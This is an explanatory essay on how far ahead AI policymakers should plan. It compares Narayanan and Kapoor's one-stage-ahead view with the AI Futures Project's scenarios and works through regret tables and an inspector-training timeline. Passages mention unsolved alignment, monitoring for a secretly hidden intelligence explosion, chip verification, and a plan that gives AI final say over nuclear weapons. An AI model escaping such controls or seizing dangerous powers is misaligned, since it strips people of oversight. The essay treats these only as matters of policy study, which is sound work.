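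Long-range forecasts look valuable if the decision-maker gets only one chance to learn, because the distant future is the most uncertain part and early warning saves money. But forecasters issue new forecasts every period, so they can correct a poor forecast for 2036 as the date approaches. Millner and Heyen gave the decision-maker an imaginary budget of accuracy to divide among forecasts for different distances. Even when adjustment was costly, most of the budget went to forecasts one to four periods ahead, and very little went beyond ten. (A period is the time between updates, which could be a day for weather or three months for inflation.)

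The result doesn't hold for decisions that people can make only once. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops two months after planting. Medical training is similar, since it takes about a decade to train a radiologist. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals that took this advice would have been short of doctors in the 2020s.

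The model also assumes that errors in both directions are equally bad and that the decision-maker can't influence how the world changes. Millner and Heyen say that the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than the whole world trying to limit it. A hospital buying AI software is in much the same position as the town, but the American and Chinese governments are not, because their choices affect how fast AI develops. Millner advises planners to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust", which is sensible for hospital software but does not apply to human extinction.

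### The dispute over distant risks

Narayanan and Kapoor think planners should look about one stage ahead. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have imagined an industrial world and prepared for it, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. For example, a town council in 1800 might have reserved land for sewers, which would have been useful whatever machines came next. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than today and people still control it, and leave whatever follows for later.

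Members of the AI Futures Project have pressed Narayanan and Kapoor for scenarios of 2035 or 2045. The two refuse in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, because they think such scenarios are meaningful only to people who already share the group's assumptions. They aren't confident about shorter periods either, and call AI's social effects in three to five years "anyone's guess".

According to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal, Narayanan and Kapoor's analogy implies that safety laws for AGI would be premature, because lawmakers would aim at the wrong problems. But Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest now in what they call resilience, which includes early warning systems, accident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also want officials to judge every AI policy partly by how much evidence it will produce. So they reject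 the strongest form of the premise about waiting.

They suggest cautiously promoting open model releases while staying ready to change course. This fits badly with the rest of their advice, because a government that changes course can't get the released models back.

The AI Futures Project replies that delaying preparation is harmful even for problems that are decades away. Narayanan and Kapoor give no date for the stage after next, so the group guesses from their analogy that it might be 50 to 100 years off. It lists four problems that people now wish earlier generations had dealt with: too little nuclear power to replace fossil fuels quickly, the US federal debt, bacteria that resist antibiotics, and unaffordable housing. The group accepts that early action helps less against distant risks, because they are harder to foresee and prevent, but it thinks early action still helps.

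These are fair examples, though hindsight makes them easy to choose. China introduced its one-child policy in 1980, partly because of hundred-year population projections. Its population is now shrinking, and the government is trying to persuade people to have more children.

The group's examples also involve dangers that people could already see. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that careless use would breed resistant bacteria, and people could act on his warning without imagining a new technology. The examples are stronger evidence for acting on visible trends than for preparing for inventions that nobody can yet describe.

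In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that some kinds of preparation are expensive. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken decades of diplomacy and even military action. They expect restrictions on powerful AI models to gain a few months at most before similar models become widely available, so governments would have to keep tightening the rules. Measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA would cost less and also help against attacks that don't involve AI.

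Much of the dispute is about how long a stage lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, so looking one stage ahead could mean thinking about 2050, well beyond the near-term view. If AI led to a century of progress in ten years, the same stage might be over by the early 2030s. Narayanan and Kapoor say their approach assumes no such sudden acceleration, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

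### What the two teams agree on

In July 2025, members of both teams attended a two-day workshop and looked for near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. They were surprised to find none. Their joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk that November.

They agree that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, and that by 2027 or 2028 it might match or beat experts on most of today's benchmarks. They also agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as people do but faster and cheaper. If strong AGI arrived within ten years, Narayanan and Kapoor would consider their framework a failure.

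Both teams say that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI should not control critical systems. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that understand the industry and watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

The three AI Futures Project authors still disagree widely with Narayanan and Kapoor about the long run. Their median dates for strong AGI at the time were 2030, 2033 and 2035, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

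Some of the shared forecasts already look doubtful. One was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. By November 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters also expected AI that could replace a company's researchers in 2027. The case for audits and whistleblower protection never depended on those forecasts, so it is as strong as it was in 2025.

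### Planning without an accurate forecast

Scenarios can reveal weaknesses in a policy even if none of them comes true. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* gives policymakers five scenarios to test their plans against, from a collapse in AI investment to an intelligence explosion. For example, a law that covers only models trained with enormous computing power might work well if progress continues to require giant data centres, but it would fail if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with far less. The Centre asked independent experts to comment on the scenarios. Their comments may have helped remove implausible details, but they can't show that the five scenarios cover everything important.

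The AI Futures Project calls its *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. It uses a version of back-casting, which means working backwards from a goal. In its story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, which would have arrived in 2030, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen as wanting the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

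Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, explains the plan on Astral Codex Ten. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. In the mid-2030s they pause development once AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use that AI to work on alignment. Around 2040, once they are very confident the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons.

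Working backwards from a goal produces deadlines. Arms treaties tend to break down after a few decades, and by one estimate a country secretly using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The countries therefore have to finish within a decade or two. The technology for inspecting data centres would take one to two years to develop, so anyone who wants the option of a deal in 2029 should start funding that work by 2027. Funding it could be worthwhile even for someone who thinks a deal is unlikely, because the research is cheap compared with what it might make possible.

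The plan assumes by design that the United States makes only good decisions, so it does not show that a deal is likely. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, praises the cautious decade for "keeping the whole thing reversible". But the plan ends with AI having the final say over nuclear weapons, which would be extremely difficult to undo.

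Robust decision making tests a plan against thousands of possible futures. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a RAND Corporation study by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, applied it to the whole 21st century. Analysts list what they are unsure about, such as future growth rates, and run a computer model with many combinations of values. For each future, they calculate a strategy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best strategy for that future. They then look for conditions in which a promising strategy fails, revise the strategy and run the model again.

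Lempert, Popper and Bankes tested strategies for economic growth and environmental protection in rich and poor regions. Strategies that fixed the pace of environmental improvement in advance did badly in some futures. A strategy that set near-term targets and relaxed them if they became too expensive did better across the range of futures.

A small example with invented costs shows how regret works:

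| Policy | AI progress stalls | Fast progress, easy to control | Fast progress, hard to control | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 100 | 90 |
| Train AI inspectors | 2 | 4 | 20 | 10 |
| Ban larger models | 30 | 50 | 10 | 46 |

If progress is fast and hard to control, the ban has the lowest loss, 10, so waiting has a regret of 90 and training inspectors has a regret of 10. Training inspectors is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is never a terrible choice. This comparison doesn't require estimating how likely each future is.

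Robust decision making still depends on judgment about which futures to include. If an analyst adds one in which AI kills everyone unless the ban is in force, the regret for every other policy becomes enormous. That one future could then determine the choice of policy, even if it is very unlikely, but leaving it out would ignore the risk altogether. The method therefore doesn't avoid the argument over tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

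### A hundred years in five-year steps

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2014, covers a long period by having a new panel of experts report about every five years. The first report, in 2016, was about life in a typical North American city in 2030. The second came out in 2021, so the third was due in 2026.

The 2016 panel expected self-driving transport to become commonplace soon, but at the end of 2024 self-driving cars still provided a tiny share of US ride-hailing trips. A permanent study lets later panels notice such errors and ask what caused them.

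Five years is a long gap for AI, though. The 2021 report came out before ChatGPT, and by the end of 2026 AI had solved several famous mathematical problems. Factory planners face a milder version of this problem, because they must choose how far ahead to plan each time they update their forecasts. Bardhan and colleagues found that adjusting this horizon as conditions change can cost much less than fixing it in advance.

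### A procedure for choosing a horizon

Someone deciding how far ahead to look can start with six questions:

1. How long will the action take to have an effect?
2. How hard would it be to undo the action, or to undo the results of doing nothing?
3. How fast is the situation changing?
4. How long would the effect last, and would someone else have produced it anyway?
5. Which observations would justify a change of plan?
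6. When will somebody check?

Take a government deciding when to train AI inspectors. Training takes two years, so it has to look at least that far ahead. Suppose it will need the inspectors once AI can complete software tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, with 80% success. If the length of task that AI can manage doubles every $d$ months, training should begin when AI can handle tasks of:

$$\frac{40}{2^{24/d}} \text{ hours}$$

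If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, the government would need to start training inspectors when AI reaches about 3.7 hours to have them ready when it reaches 40 hours. With a doubling time of four months, training would need to start at 38 minutes. The METR result of May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the government would have had about two months left to start at the slower pace and would have been about nine months late at the faster one. If it waited until AI reached 40 hours to start training, it would have no trained inspectors for two years.

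Training inspectors too early is a fairly small mistake, since they can do other work. People with very different views of 2060 could all want inspectors in 2028, so it hardly matters whether the effect lasts until 2060. The government can concentrate on forecasting the next few years.

An energy ministry considering a nuclear plant for data centres has to look much further ahead. If the plant opens in 2037 and needs 25 years of sales to repay its cost, demand up to 2062 matters. If homes and factories would buy the electricity anyway, the ministry may not have to forecast AI that far ahead. Otherwise, it might prefer several smaller plants that it can order one at a time.

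A useful signpost comes with a measurement, a threshold and an action that people have agreed in advance. The government might decide to double its intake of trainees if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles twice within eight months, and to cut the intake if that length doesn't increase for a year. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into an early warning system that could supply such measurements. According to their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, it would show when agents are capable enough to have large effects in particular fields.

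Reviews should be frequent enough that a surprise can still change the plan. If AI's abilities double every four months, they will double fifteen times in five years, an increase of more than 30,000-fold. Planners who review every three months would notice the change before the next doubling. The energy ministry can review its plans less often, but it should always do so before signing a contract that it can't cancel.
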